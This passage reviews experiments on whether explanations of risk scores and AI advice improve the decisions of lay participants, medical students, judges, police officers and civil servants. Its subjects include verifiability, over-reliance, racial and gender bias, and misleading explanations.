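*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the tool's answer. For example, checking a proposed route through a large maze is much faster than finding one, so the tool can search for a route and the person can catch its mistakes. Feature attributions describe how the tool reached its answer, but they usually don't help the person tell whether that answer is right. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore care much less than Rudin does about whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

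Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the tool's prediction in five of them, and in all five, people with the tool did better than either the people or the tool alone. In another three, people given explanations also did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the tool's predictions and its confidence. In the remaining 21, including four on pretrial release or reoffending, people with the tool and its explanations did not do better than both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

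Nobody at a bail hearing can verify whether the defendant will come back to court. A judge using the points table that Rudin reprints can confirm every entry behind a total of 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest. But if she predicts that everyone with this score will be arrested, she will be wrong about more than a quarter of them, and no explanation of the table could show her which ones. Testing the probability requires counting how many people in a large group with that score are later arrested.

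An official can check today whether the score rests on correct entries, as in Mercedes's case, and whether it leaves out something important. A counsellor who learns that the tool does not take job offers into account can discount a high score for someone who has just signed a contract. Such checks are useful, but they can find a fault in the basis for a score without showing whether the prediction is wrong. Fok and Weld point out that a tool can be right for the wrong reason. In a maze, for example, it may pick the correct exit even if the route it shows passes through a wall. Likewise, removing the false entry lowered Mercedes's score but did not show that he would stay out of trouble.

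This uncertainty also affects how to judge the official. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records and identical predictions, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If we judge reliance by outcomes, following the tool was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although no lender could have told them apart. They prefer to ask whether the tool was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew at the time. Experiments on reoffending mostly measure over-reliance by outcomes, so they count some sensible decisions that turned out badly. A change in the rate of over-reliance when explanations are added is still informative, especially alongside the change in how often people follow correct predictions.

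### Gains and losses in a medical experiment

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both changes in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. Their questions came from a medical exam bank, so each had one correct answer that a good enough student could have known, whereas predictions about defendants or jobseekers can't be made with that certainty.

The participants were 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each read 15 cases and divided 100 points among five possible drugs, once before and once after seeing a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o. About half, chosen at random, also saw the model's written reasoning. Accuracy was the share of points given to the correct drug. The model was right 73.4% of the time, and the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test.

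Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6, but the main table in that draft has 6.3 and 4.9. If the gain *g* and the loss *h* stayed the same at every level of tool accuracy, explanations would help on average when the tool was right in more than a fraction *h*/(*g* + *h*) of cases.

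| | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft, abstract | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% |
| 2025 version | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |

On the earlier figures, explaining a wrong answer does slightly more harm than explaining a correct one does good, so explanations help overall if the tool is right more than about 52% of the time. On the later figures, explaining a wrong answer does less harm than explaining a correct one does good. Using those later figures, an agency that gave losses of accuracy twice the weight of equal gains would need a tool that was right 61% of the time.

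The assumption of constant effects is doubtful, however. When the model was wrong, students without explanations put only 14.3% of their points on the correct drug. The bad advice alone had caused most of the harm, which left little room for explanations to lower the figure further. With explanations, it was 9.4%. The drop was larger among students who had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, which is the situation in which an official is supposed to act as a safeguard. Their accuracy was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

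Students who were better than average but unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. The model would have to be right about 78% of the time for these students to break even, and its actual accuracy was lower. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from an exploratory split into small groups.

Showing the model's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Without explanations, they kept 18.2% of their points on the correct drug when the model was wrong, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. Explanations lowered these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%, cutting the gap between the groups by nearly half. No group did better on average than the model alone. The best group averaged 72.1%, while a student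 who put every point on the model's single recommendation would have expected 73.4%.

Other medical experiments suggest that the balance of benefit and harm depends on the reader. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct ones brought no significant gain. In work on skin disease, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but experienced primary care doctors benefited either way.

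Even an explanation that people can check, such as a citation, can persuade them to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one. The study compared answers that happened to have citations with answers that did not, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Still, such a large drop suggests that giving people a source does not by itself make them check it.

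## Experiments with lay participants predicting reoffending

To test explanations of risk scores in criminal justice, researchers use past cases with known outcomes. They usually recruit several hundred members of the public through a paid-task website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant reads brief profiles of real defendants and predicts which of them missed court or were arrested again. Some participants see only the profile, some also see a risk score, and some see the profile, the score and an explanation of the score. Participants are assigned to these groups at random, so a difference between the last two groups is good evidence of the explanation's effect.

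Outcomes are known only for defendants whom a court released. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, started from records of 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large American counties. They removed incomplete records, everyone still in jail at trial, and some smaller groups, which left 47,141 people. Their participants therefore never saw the defendants whom judges had thought too risky to release.

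### Predictions with and without an explanation

In March 2019, Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would miss court or have a new arrest before trial, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each participant estimated the likelihood in 40 cases, in steps of 10%. One group saw an explanation listing the facts that had notably raised or lowered a risk tool's prediction. Other groups saw the tool's prediction already filled in as their answer, made their own prediction before seeing it, or learned the true outcome after each case.

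Green and Chen scored each prediction with

$$\text{score} = 1 - (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 for a defendant who stays out of trouble and 0.51 for one who does not. The last row of the table is a calculation from the share of bad outcomes in the cases that participants saw, 32.3% for defendants and 26.0% for loans.

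| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the profile alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participants with the profile and the tool's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The tool itself | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% in every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Participants did better when they saw the tool's prediction, but adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference in either task. Even with the prediction, they did slightly worse than if they had answered 30% for every profile. They may not have known how common bad outcomes were, and the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Still, there is little sign that they had any insight of their own that an explanation could build on.

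Green and Chen also asked whether people leaned on the tool more when it predicted well. They measured its influence on each answer as

$$I = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

where *r* is the tool's prediction and *b* is what people without the tool predicted for the same case, on average. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the tool, and 1 means that she adopted its prediction. In the bail task, people with explanations relied on the tool less in cases where its prediction turned out better, and so did people with the bare prediction. Explanations did not help participants judge the tool's overall accuracy either.

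Green and Chen write in their abstract that participants did not adjust their reliance in any condition, but their results show one exception. In the loan task, people with explanations relied on the tool more when it predicted well (*p* = 0.006). However, Green and Chen ran ten such tests, and the probability of getting at least one result that strong by chance in ten tests is about 6%.

The negative results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Only the group that received feedback learned any outcomes, so the other groups had almost no basis for judging the tool's accuracy. The test also measures reliance by how each case turned out, a standard that Fok and Weld argue against.

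### Rules, shares and counterfactuals

Other teams tested different explanations and got similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used a rule that determined the tool's prediction regardless of the person's other details. An invented example is "more than three prior offences, therefore reoffends". Half of their 300 participants predicted reoffending from COMPAS data, and the other half used census data to predict whether someone had a high income. Each participant answered 50 yes-or-no questions and learned the outcome after each one.

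On the COMPAS cases, people without the tool were right 63.7% of the time, and neither the tool's predictions nor the explanations changed accuracy significantly. The tool was right about 69% of the time, so people had little to gain from it. On the census cases, where the tool was right about 84% of the time, its predictions improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly increase this difference. Of the 100 people who had the tool's help with COMPAS cases, 13 were more accurate than the tool. Ten of them had no explanations and three did, a difference that could be due to chance.

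The experiment had only 50 people in each group, and accuracy varied by about nine percentage points from person to person, so it could easily have missed a real difference of three points between groups.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested both SHAP and counterfactual explanations, the two methods that dominate the technical literature. Each of its 559 participants rated 30 defendants from the ProPublica data on a scale from 0 to 10. One group saw all six of the tool's inputs, separated into those that raised the score and those that lowered it, and ordered by SHAP value. Another saw only the most influential input in each direction. Two more groups saw three altered versions of each defendant that would have moved the score across the high-risk threshold. The altered versions could differ in any input for one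 of these groups, but only in age, prior convictions and the level of the charge for the other.

The table uses Green and Chen's scoring rule, under which the tool scored 0.80. The last column shows each group's improvement over unaided participants as a share of the gap between the unaided participants' score and the tool's.

| Shown with the profile | Average score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
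| Risk score alone | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all inputs by SHAP share | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and the top input in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals, any input | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals, three inputs | 0.74 | 38% |

No explanation improved on showing the score alone. All four groups given explanations covered less of the distance than the group given only the score, which is consistent with the explanations having no effect or a small negative one.

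When the score was wrong, people who saw counterfactuals in which any input could change did significantly better than people who saw only the score. No other type of explanation had this effect. But this group's overall average was no higher, so they probably did a little worse when the score was right. Seeing three examples of how the tool might have decided otherwise could well have made people trust every score less, which would explain both results. One participant reported lowering the prediction whenever a defendant was close to the age at which the tool would have given a lower score.

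The software also generated varied counterfactuals at random, rather than the smallest-change kind described earlier. Participants complained of extreme age differences and very high numbers of convictions in these examples, and some stopped reading them.

Unlike Green and Chen, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people relied on the tool more when it was more accurate. This was equally true of people who saw only the score, so explanations were not the reason. However, Green and Chen compared single predictions, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared participants, each with a set of 30 cases, and the tool happened to be more accurate on some sets than others. Ibrahim and colleagues also left out the 17% of participants whose answers went beyond the tool's score or moved away from it.

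They also tested whether participants could judge their own performance, the tool's accuracy and its fairness, and whether they relied on it less when it was less fair. With five groups, there were 20 tests, and participants passed two. People shown the freer counterfactuals judged the tool's accuracy correctly, and people shown the full SHAP list judged its fairness correctly. Since chance would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, neither finding is a firm basis for choosing an explanation.

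### Unfamiliar defendants and explanations that people can explore

In all these experiments, the defendants resembled those in the tool's training data. A county that adopts a tool from elsewhere, or keeps one while crime and policing change, may use it on defendants who differ from those in the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that the usual design favors the tool and gives people few chances to contribute. They therefore added cases unlike the training data, for instance by testing a tool on younger defendants after training it on older ones.

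People with the tool tended to do worse than the tool alone on familiar cases. The gap shrank on unfamiliar ones, and in the reoffending tasks people occasionally did slightly better than the tool. They were also less likely to agree with the tool's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones, so over-reliance was lower where the tool was weakest. When the task was to guess someone's profession from a short biography, however, people agreed with the tool more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

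Some participants could also change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They found the tool more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but their predictions were no better. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask officials whether they find an explanation helpful. In an exploratory analysis of the reoffending tasks, these participants were more likely to fixate on age and race, less likely to name the inputs that mattered most to the tool, and wrong more often when they disagreed with it. They may have explored the tool to confirm what they already believed, which is close to selective adherence.

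Reviews of the wider literature support the same conclusion, though less decisively. Liu and colleagues cite 13 studies to support the claim that AI advice improves people's performance on hard predictions but seldom makes them better than the AI alone. The main exception they discuss is an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people with AI did better than the AI alone at judging the tone of product reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. People and the AI were about equally good at those tasks to begin with, whereas the tool is usually better than unaided people at predicting reoffending.

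Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite eight studies in which explanations helped people work with AI and ten in which explanations made performance worse. They add that the benefit can depend on how much participants know about the task. These counts make it hard to maintain that explanations reliably help, but they do not give the size of an average effect, because they treat small and large experiments alike and combine different tasks, such as bail decisions and trivia questions.

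### Race, gender and the inputs that stand in for them

Explanations might still make decisions fairer if they helped people notice when a tool treated groups differently. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants saw the tool's prediction without an explanation. When the prediction was higher than what unaided participants expected, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants, meaning that participants gave it the same weight as their own view, but only 0.12 for white defendants. The tool did not use race. With explanations, the gap in influence was no longer statistically significant, but people still tended to predict more risk than the tool did for black defendants and less for white ones.

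By contrast, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lowered the tool's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The extra reduction was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale with the score alone and 0.59 points with the freer counterfactuals. Some participants had heard that such algorithms were biased, and one wrote that they had lowered African-American defendants' scores for that reason. No explanation significantly narrowed the racial gap in participants' own false alarms. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found no evidence of any racial difference in how people used the score. The three experiments produced different results, so it would be rash to assume that judges respond in any one of these ways.

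Goyal and colleagues tested more directly whether an explanation reveals a tool's bias. They studied gender bias in small loans, so their findings bear only indirectly on bail. Their 350 participants first judged ten loan applicants using a tool deliberately biased to predict on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. For some participants the tool's bias came directly from the applicant's gender, while for others it came through a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic. The proxy was the applicant's university, since some applicants had attended women's colleges. The explanation was a chart showing how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

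When the chart showed gender, people who saw it were more likely to call the tool unfair than people who saw only the prediction, but they also approved fewer women. When the chart showed the university, it did not help people notice the bias, and they again approved fewer women. Some took the chart as information about the colleges. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

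This result is troubling for anyone who expects officials to correct a biased tool once they can see how it works. The explanation seems to have given participants a reason to accept an unfair prediction, even when they recognised it as unfair. Accuracy also rose, but partly because the researchers had assigned genders so that being female was linked with late repayment. Warnings about the bias offset some of the harm, but participants given both warnings and explanations approved women at no fairer a rate than those given neither.

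Criminal records and addresses can also be proxies for race, but an official would have to know this already, because a list of influential inputs does not identify proxies.

### When participants decide as well as predict

In most of these experiments, participants only estimate how likely a bad outcome is. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, 2,140 participants also decided whether to detain defendants or to approve government loans for home improvements. The researchers could therefore compare the decisions of people who perceived the same risk, only some of whom had seen a risk score.

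In an earlier experiment, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they were shown a risk score. The students may only have revised their estimates of risk. Green and Chen could separate such revisions from a change in how people weigh risk. Suppose that without a score, people detain 40% of the defendants they consider a 40% risk and 50% of those they consider a 60% risk. If they detain 35% and 55% of these groups when shown a score, the same difference in estimated risk has a larger effect on their decisions.

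They found a shift of this kind in the bail task. Scores made predictions more accurate, but they also made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, scores made participants more cautious at every level of perceived risk and reduced government aid by 8.3%. Both tasks compared having a score with having none, so they did not test whether an explanation would add to the shift. But an explanation that made predictions more accurate would not necessarily reverse it, because accuracy and caution rose together here.

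### How the question changes the answer

The format in which participants give their predictions matters a great deal. Fogliato and colleagues showed people profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania courts. Participants gave both a probability of rearrest within three years and a yes-or-no prediction. The bonus rewarded accuracy on both questions, so the best strategy for earning it was to answer "yes" whenever the probability was above 50%. Only about a third of the 531 participants always did so. Participants still predicted an arrest in roughly a quarter of the cases where they put the probability below 50%.

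The table compares people's yes-or-no answers, given with the tool's help, to the answers a researcher would have inferred from their probability estimates.

| | Yes-or-no answers | Inferred from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| False alarms among people with no new arrest | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Misses among people with a new arrest | 32.0% | 40.4% |

Accuracy is nearly the same, but the kinds of error differ. A researcher who inferred the answers would have thought participants were more lenient than they actually were.

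Measured reliance changed even more. People who made a first prediction and then saw the tool's moved their probabilities 37% of the way towards the tool's on average. But they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and their agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, perhaps partly because they saw the tool's probability but not a yes-or-no prediction. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that did show a yes-or-no prediction, people who revised their answers moved towards it far more often.

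In the experiments on explanations, Alufaisan and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers, while the other two teams asked for probabilities or ratings. An explanation might change one kind of answer but not the other, so a finding of "no effect" applies only to the kind the researchers collected.

Whether people make their own prediction before or after seeing the tool's score also matters. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants who predicted first ended up 13.3 percentage points from the tool's probability on average, while those who saw it at once ended up 16.1 points away. This is the opposite of what one would expect from anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number one sees. Accuracy was almost identical either way. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, predicting first slightly raised the average score for defendants, from 0.774 to 0.782. An agency that tries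 to curb over-reliance by changing the order of judgement should expect the effect to vary.

Participants also work fast. Half of the assessments in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment took ten seconds or less, even after the researchers had turned away about 900 people who failed checks on whether they were reading the profiles. The pay gives participants little reason to slow down. Green and Chen's bonus in 2019 was at most five cents per prediction. By their formula, a typical participant who had the tool's help in the bail task would have earned only about six cents more over the whole session by copying every prediction. If people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes, many would sensibly skip the explanation. Its failure to help would then be partly due to the experiment's small reward for careful work.

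### From online participants to officials

Green and Chen defend the use of lay participants. They cite research finding that judges showed many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and that finance professionals were more prone than lay people to some errors about risk. They add that in their earlier experiments, lay participants responded to scores in ways that resembled patterns in court records. Fogliato and colleagues partly agree, saying they would not be surprised if judges made much the same predictions as their own participants.

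They object that judges do not simply turn predictions into decisions. In the Pennsylvania records, each step up the state's offence gravity scale was associated with a 63% increase in the odds of a sentence of incarceration, but only a 5% increase in the odds that participants would predict a new arrest. Among people convicted of drug offences, courts incarcerated 68% of those with felonies and 21% of those with misdemeanours, although nearly equal shares had a new arrest (47% and 45%). These are sentencing decisions, in which punishment counts for more than it should at a bail hearing. Still, an explanation could change a judge's view of the risk without changing the sentence.

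The experiments also leave out errors in the input data, the kind of mistake that explanations are best placed to expose. In Green and Chen's 2019 study and in Ibrahim and colleagues', the profile contained every input the tool had used. Participants had no court file to compare it with and no lawyer to dispute an entry. They could not have detected a false pending charge like the one in Mercedes's case, with or without an explanation. The ideal user from the previous section would have gained nothing from explanations in these conditions, so the null results provide little evidence about whether explanations help officials find bad data. They are better evidence against the idea that an explanation lets someone with no further information tell which predictions will be wrong.

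Online participants are not accountable for their predictions. No supervisor notices when they depart from a score, they don't have to give written reasons, and no newspaper blames them if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Any over-reliance they show therefore cannot come from pressure to conform, apart from the incentive of a small bonus. Officials may follow scores more than these participants do because they could be blamed for departing from them, or less because they resent the tool or know the case better. Experiments with lay participants cannot establish which is true.

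Green and Chen propose a limited role for such studies, as an early test before agencies run trials with professionals and put a tool into use. They argue that court records give better evidence of what judges do but take years to accumulate, and that by the time a problem shows up in them, many defendants have already passed through the system.

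## Experiments with judges, police officers and caseworkers

Officials are harder to recruit than online participants, and most experiments with them are small and use invented cases. But officials bring training, habits and opinions about the tool that lay participants lack.

### Eight judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight sitting state judges, four from the Mountain region of the United States and four from the Southwest. The judges averaged 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the PSA. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while working through hypothetical cases, and together they made about 35 decisions. The researchers adapted the cases from real records in an Iowa county and made up the names.

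For each defendant, the judge read the charge, the risk factors, the scores and a recommendation on a scale from A (least restrictive) to F, and then chose release conditions. After choosing, the judge saw the counterfactuals, which were single changes to the record, such as one fewer missed court date, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. The judge could then revise the decision or keep it.

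The judges almost always mistook the counterfactual changes for facts about the defendant. One asked whether the man now had one missed court date instead of two. When the screen listed changes in both directions, another could not tell which set to believe. A hypothetical pending charge was especially confusing because the judges wanted to know what the charge was, whereas the PSA treats all pending charges alike. Some judges changed their answers because of the hypothetical changes. Once the researchers explained that the changes were not real, one judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The judges returned to their original decisions and ignored the counterfactuals.

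After the first four interviews, the researchers gave the other four judges a live presentation with concrete suggestions, such as using a counterfactual about age to adjust the recommendation for someone aged 22 or 23. These judges could summarise what a counterfactual was, but they behaved like the first four when given a case. None of the eight judges changed a decision because of a counterfactual. The initial misreading also matters, because a judge who made the same mistake in court could detain someone over a conviction that never happened.

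Yacoby and colleagues suspect the cause is the judges' legal training rather than a lack of statistical training. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. That question changes something a person did in the case at hand, whereas a PSA counterfactual shows how the tool works by changing the defendant's past, which was already fixed at the time of arrest. The judges took it to be about a different defendant, who was not their concern.

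This account is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without legal training. The account also does not fit well with one of the paper's own examples. In an employment discrimination case, a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of another race or gender. Judges are used to this question, which also involves imagining a person with different characteristics to find out how a decision was reached. The interview format may have added to the confusion, because the judges had already decided when they were shown what looked like new evidence and asked if they wanted to reconsider.

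It was also fairly reasonable for the judges to ignore the counterfactuals. The researchers had not planted false entries that a counterfactual could expose, and a counterfactual contains no information about whether the defendant will come back to court. One judge described two possible uses. If a single factor moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, the judge would want to know why the PSA was so sensitive. If an old missed court date had changed the recommendation, the judge might ask the lawyers at a hearing what had happened. The second use is close to what helped Mercedes, but the judges had no lawyers to ask during the interviews.

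Eight judges are too few to show that counterfactuals never change decisions. Even if 30% of judges would use them, a random sample of eight would include no such judge about 6% of the time. This sample was also not random, since the researchers found the judges through direct requests and referrals. The study is much stronger evidence that this display confuses judges, because all eight misread it.

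The judges' comments on the PSA itself suggest a simpler explanation might have helped. One judge objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a young defendant with no record, apparently thinking the score counted charges. The score was probably due to the defendant's age, and a line showing the points for age would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

### Dutch police officers and escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested explanations with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to help close off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location officers would probably favour. In the robbery, it was the one near the highway, because such robbers nearly always escape in fast cars.

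The researchers chose at random whether the system recommended the favoured location and whether it gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by the highway. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7 and picked a location. The task concerned escape routes, so the results are only indirect evidence about risk scores for people.

| Average trust | Without explanation | With explanation |
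|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

In the main analysis, a match raised trust by 0.38 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Explanations raised it by 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the effect could easily be zero. An experiment this precise has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 points and could well miss an effect half that size. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might find a small effect, but they doubt it would matter in practice.

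Based on the table, any such effect may occur mainly when the recommendation went against the officers' judgement, which is when an explanation can contribute most. However, the difference between the two rows could be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). When the recommendation matched their judgement, the explanation mostly repeated what officers already knew, because the researchers had based its content on what officers told them.

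The article concludes that officers "trust and follow" recommendations that match their judgement. The evidence that officers trust these recommendations is better than the evidence that they follow them. In the main results, the researchers examine following only through its link with trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following, so the 0.38 points gained from a match would move an officer from a 50% chance of following to about 52%. The researchers also had a group of officers who got no recommendation, but they left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. A comparison with that group could have shown whether the recommendations changed where officers chose to go.

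### Retired officers and crime hotspots

A more recent experiment on predictive policing compared several forms of explanation. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, recruited 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people. They had wanted serving officers, but those they approached hesitated to take part because of the debate about the EU's AI Act. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a hotspot on a map for a police patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw an explanation in text, graphics or both, or no explanation.

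Retired officers who saw text and graphics together reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. The paper calls this increase significant but reports no statistical test for it. The 12 officers were split into four groups of about three, so one or two trusting individuals could account for the gap. Among the lay participants, with 45 per group, the explanations had no detectable effect on trust. These participants did rate the graphics, alone or with text, as more useful than no explanation. However, the analysis appears to treat each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people, which makes this result less certain.

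No form of explanation made either group better at following the assistant when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The officers chose the correct hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and the lay participants in about three. The assistant was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so an officer who always followed the notes would have done slightly better. But the researchers had decided in advance which hotspot counted as correct, since nobody can establish this in real life, so the explanations may have contained nothing that would help a careful reader find the right answer.

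The written comments are more informative. Half of the officers said they did their own reasoning before looking at the assistant's choice. Twelve lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work. This is the kind of reliance that Mehrotra and colleagues hoped to prevent, and it fits the account of over-reliance that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes. One retired officer thought that using AI to predict crime was fundamentally wrong because nobody can train a system to do policing, an objection that explaining a particular recommendation does not answer.

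### Do officials defer to algorithms more than to experts?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three much larger experiments in the Netherlands that directly tested whether people defer blindly to algorithms, although they did not test explanations. Participants played members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who followed the score had to dismiss someone with a mixed or good evaluation.

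In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 citizens, 11.1% dismissed the lowest-scored teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. The combined sample was large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so a strong automation bias in this task is unlikely. Among 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, the algorithm had less influence than the consultants (4.8% compared with 8.6%).

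The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scored teacher a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed her.

| Participants and teacher's surname | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, Dutch surname | 10.6% | 6.2% |
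| Citizens, Moroccan surname | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, Dutch surname | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Civil servants, Moroccan surname | 2.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, citizens dismissed 12.3% of the teachers with a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of those with a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as selective adherence, but the evidence is modest, with a *p*-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test and 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. Nearly all of the difference came from the consultants' scores, and it was only one percentage point when the scores came from the algorithm. This contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, but the experiment is weak evidence that people use algorithmic scores in this selective way.

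Another limitation of the design is that the Moroccan surname always belonged to the teacher with the lowest score, so participants might have been readier to dismiss her whatever her score was. That would be discrimination, but it would not show that they were using the score selectively.

The result reversed among civil servants, who dismissed 5.0% of the teachers with a Moroccan surname and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor and wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked about public bodies' use of algorithms.

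Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the source of the score made no significant difference. But they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to look fair, especially since the survey panel had links to the government. They warn that deference could grow as officials get used to reliable systems, as it seems to have done in aviation.

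### Explanations that suit the work, and explanations that mislead

Explanations may help child welfare screeners more than they helped the judges. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a tool much like Allegheny County's, with 461 inputs. The researchers first watched the screeners work without the tool. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each referral, much of it listing facts that suggested danger or safety and weighing them against each other.

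The researchers then built five displays to accompany the score and ran user studies with 12 non-experts and 13 experts. Based on these studies and their interviews, Zytek and colleagues suggest that feature attribution is the most useful kind of explanation for screeners. This fits Yacoby and colleagues' recommendation, drawn from their own study, that explanations should match how users already reason. A team that sorts facts into risks and protections will easily recognise a chart that groups them the same way.

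The resemblance could also mislead a team, because an input that raises the score may not be a danger to the child. Screeners may find a display useful without making better decisions with it, as happened with Liu and colleagues' lay participants.

An explanation can also lead people to trust a bad tool. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this with law students and a model for bail decisions. They treated the model as a black box but deliberately built it to be readable, so they could compare whether people trusted it when they saw how it really worked and when they saw only an explanation. They call an explanation misleading when these two verdicts differ, and they report that such explanations can manipulate trust. Students may be easier to fool than experienced judges, and people who trust a model may not follow it in a particular case. Still, an agency that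 chose the explanation its staff trusted most would have no protection against misleading explanations.

### Confirmation of prior judgement

In these experiments, officials more often used the tool to confirm what they already thought than followed it blindly, which is the common fear about risk scores. The Dutch officers trusted recommendations that matched their judgement, and one of the eight judges described following the PSA when its recommendation was close to the judge's own view. The civil servants mostly disregarded a score when a written evaluation contradicted it.

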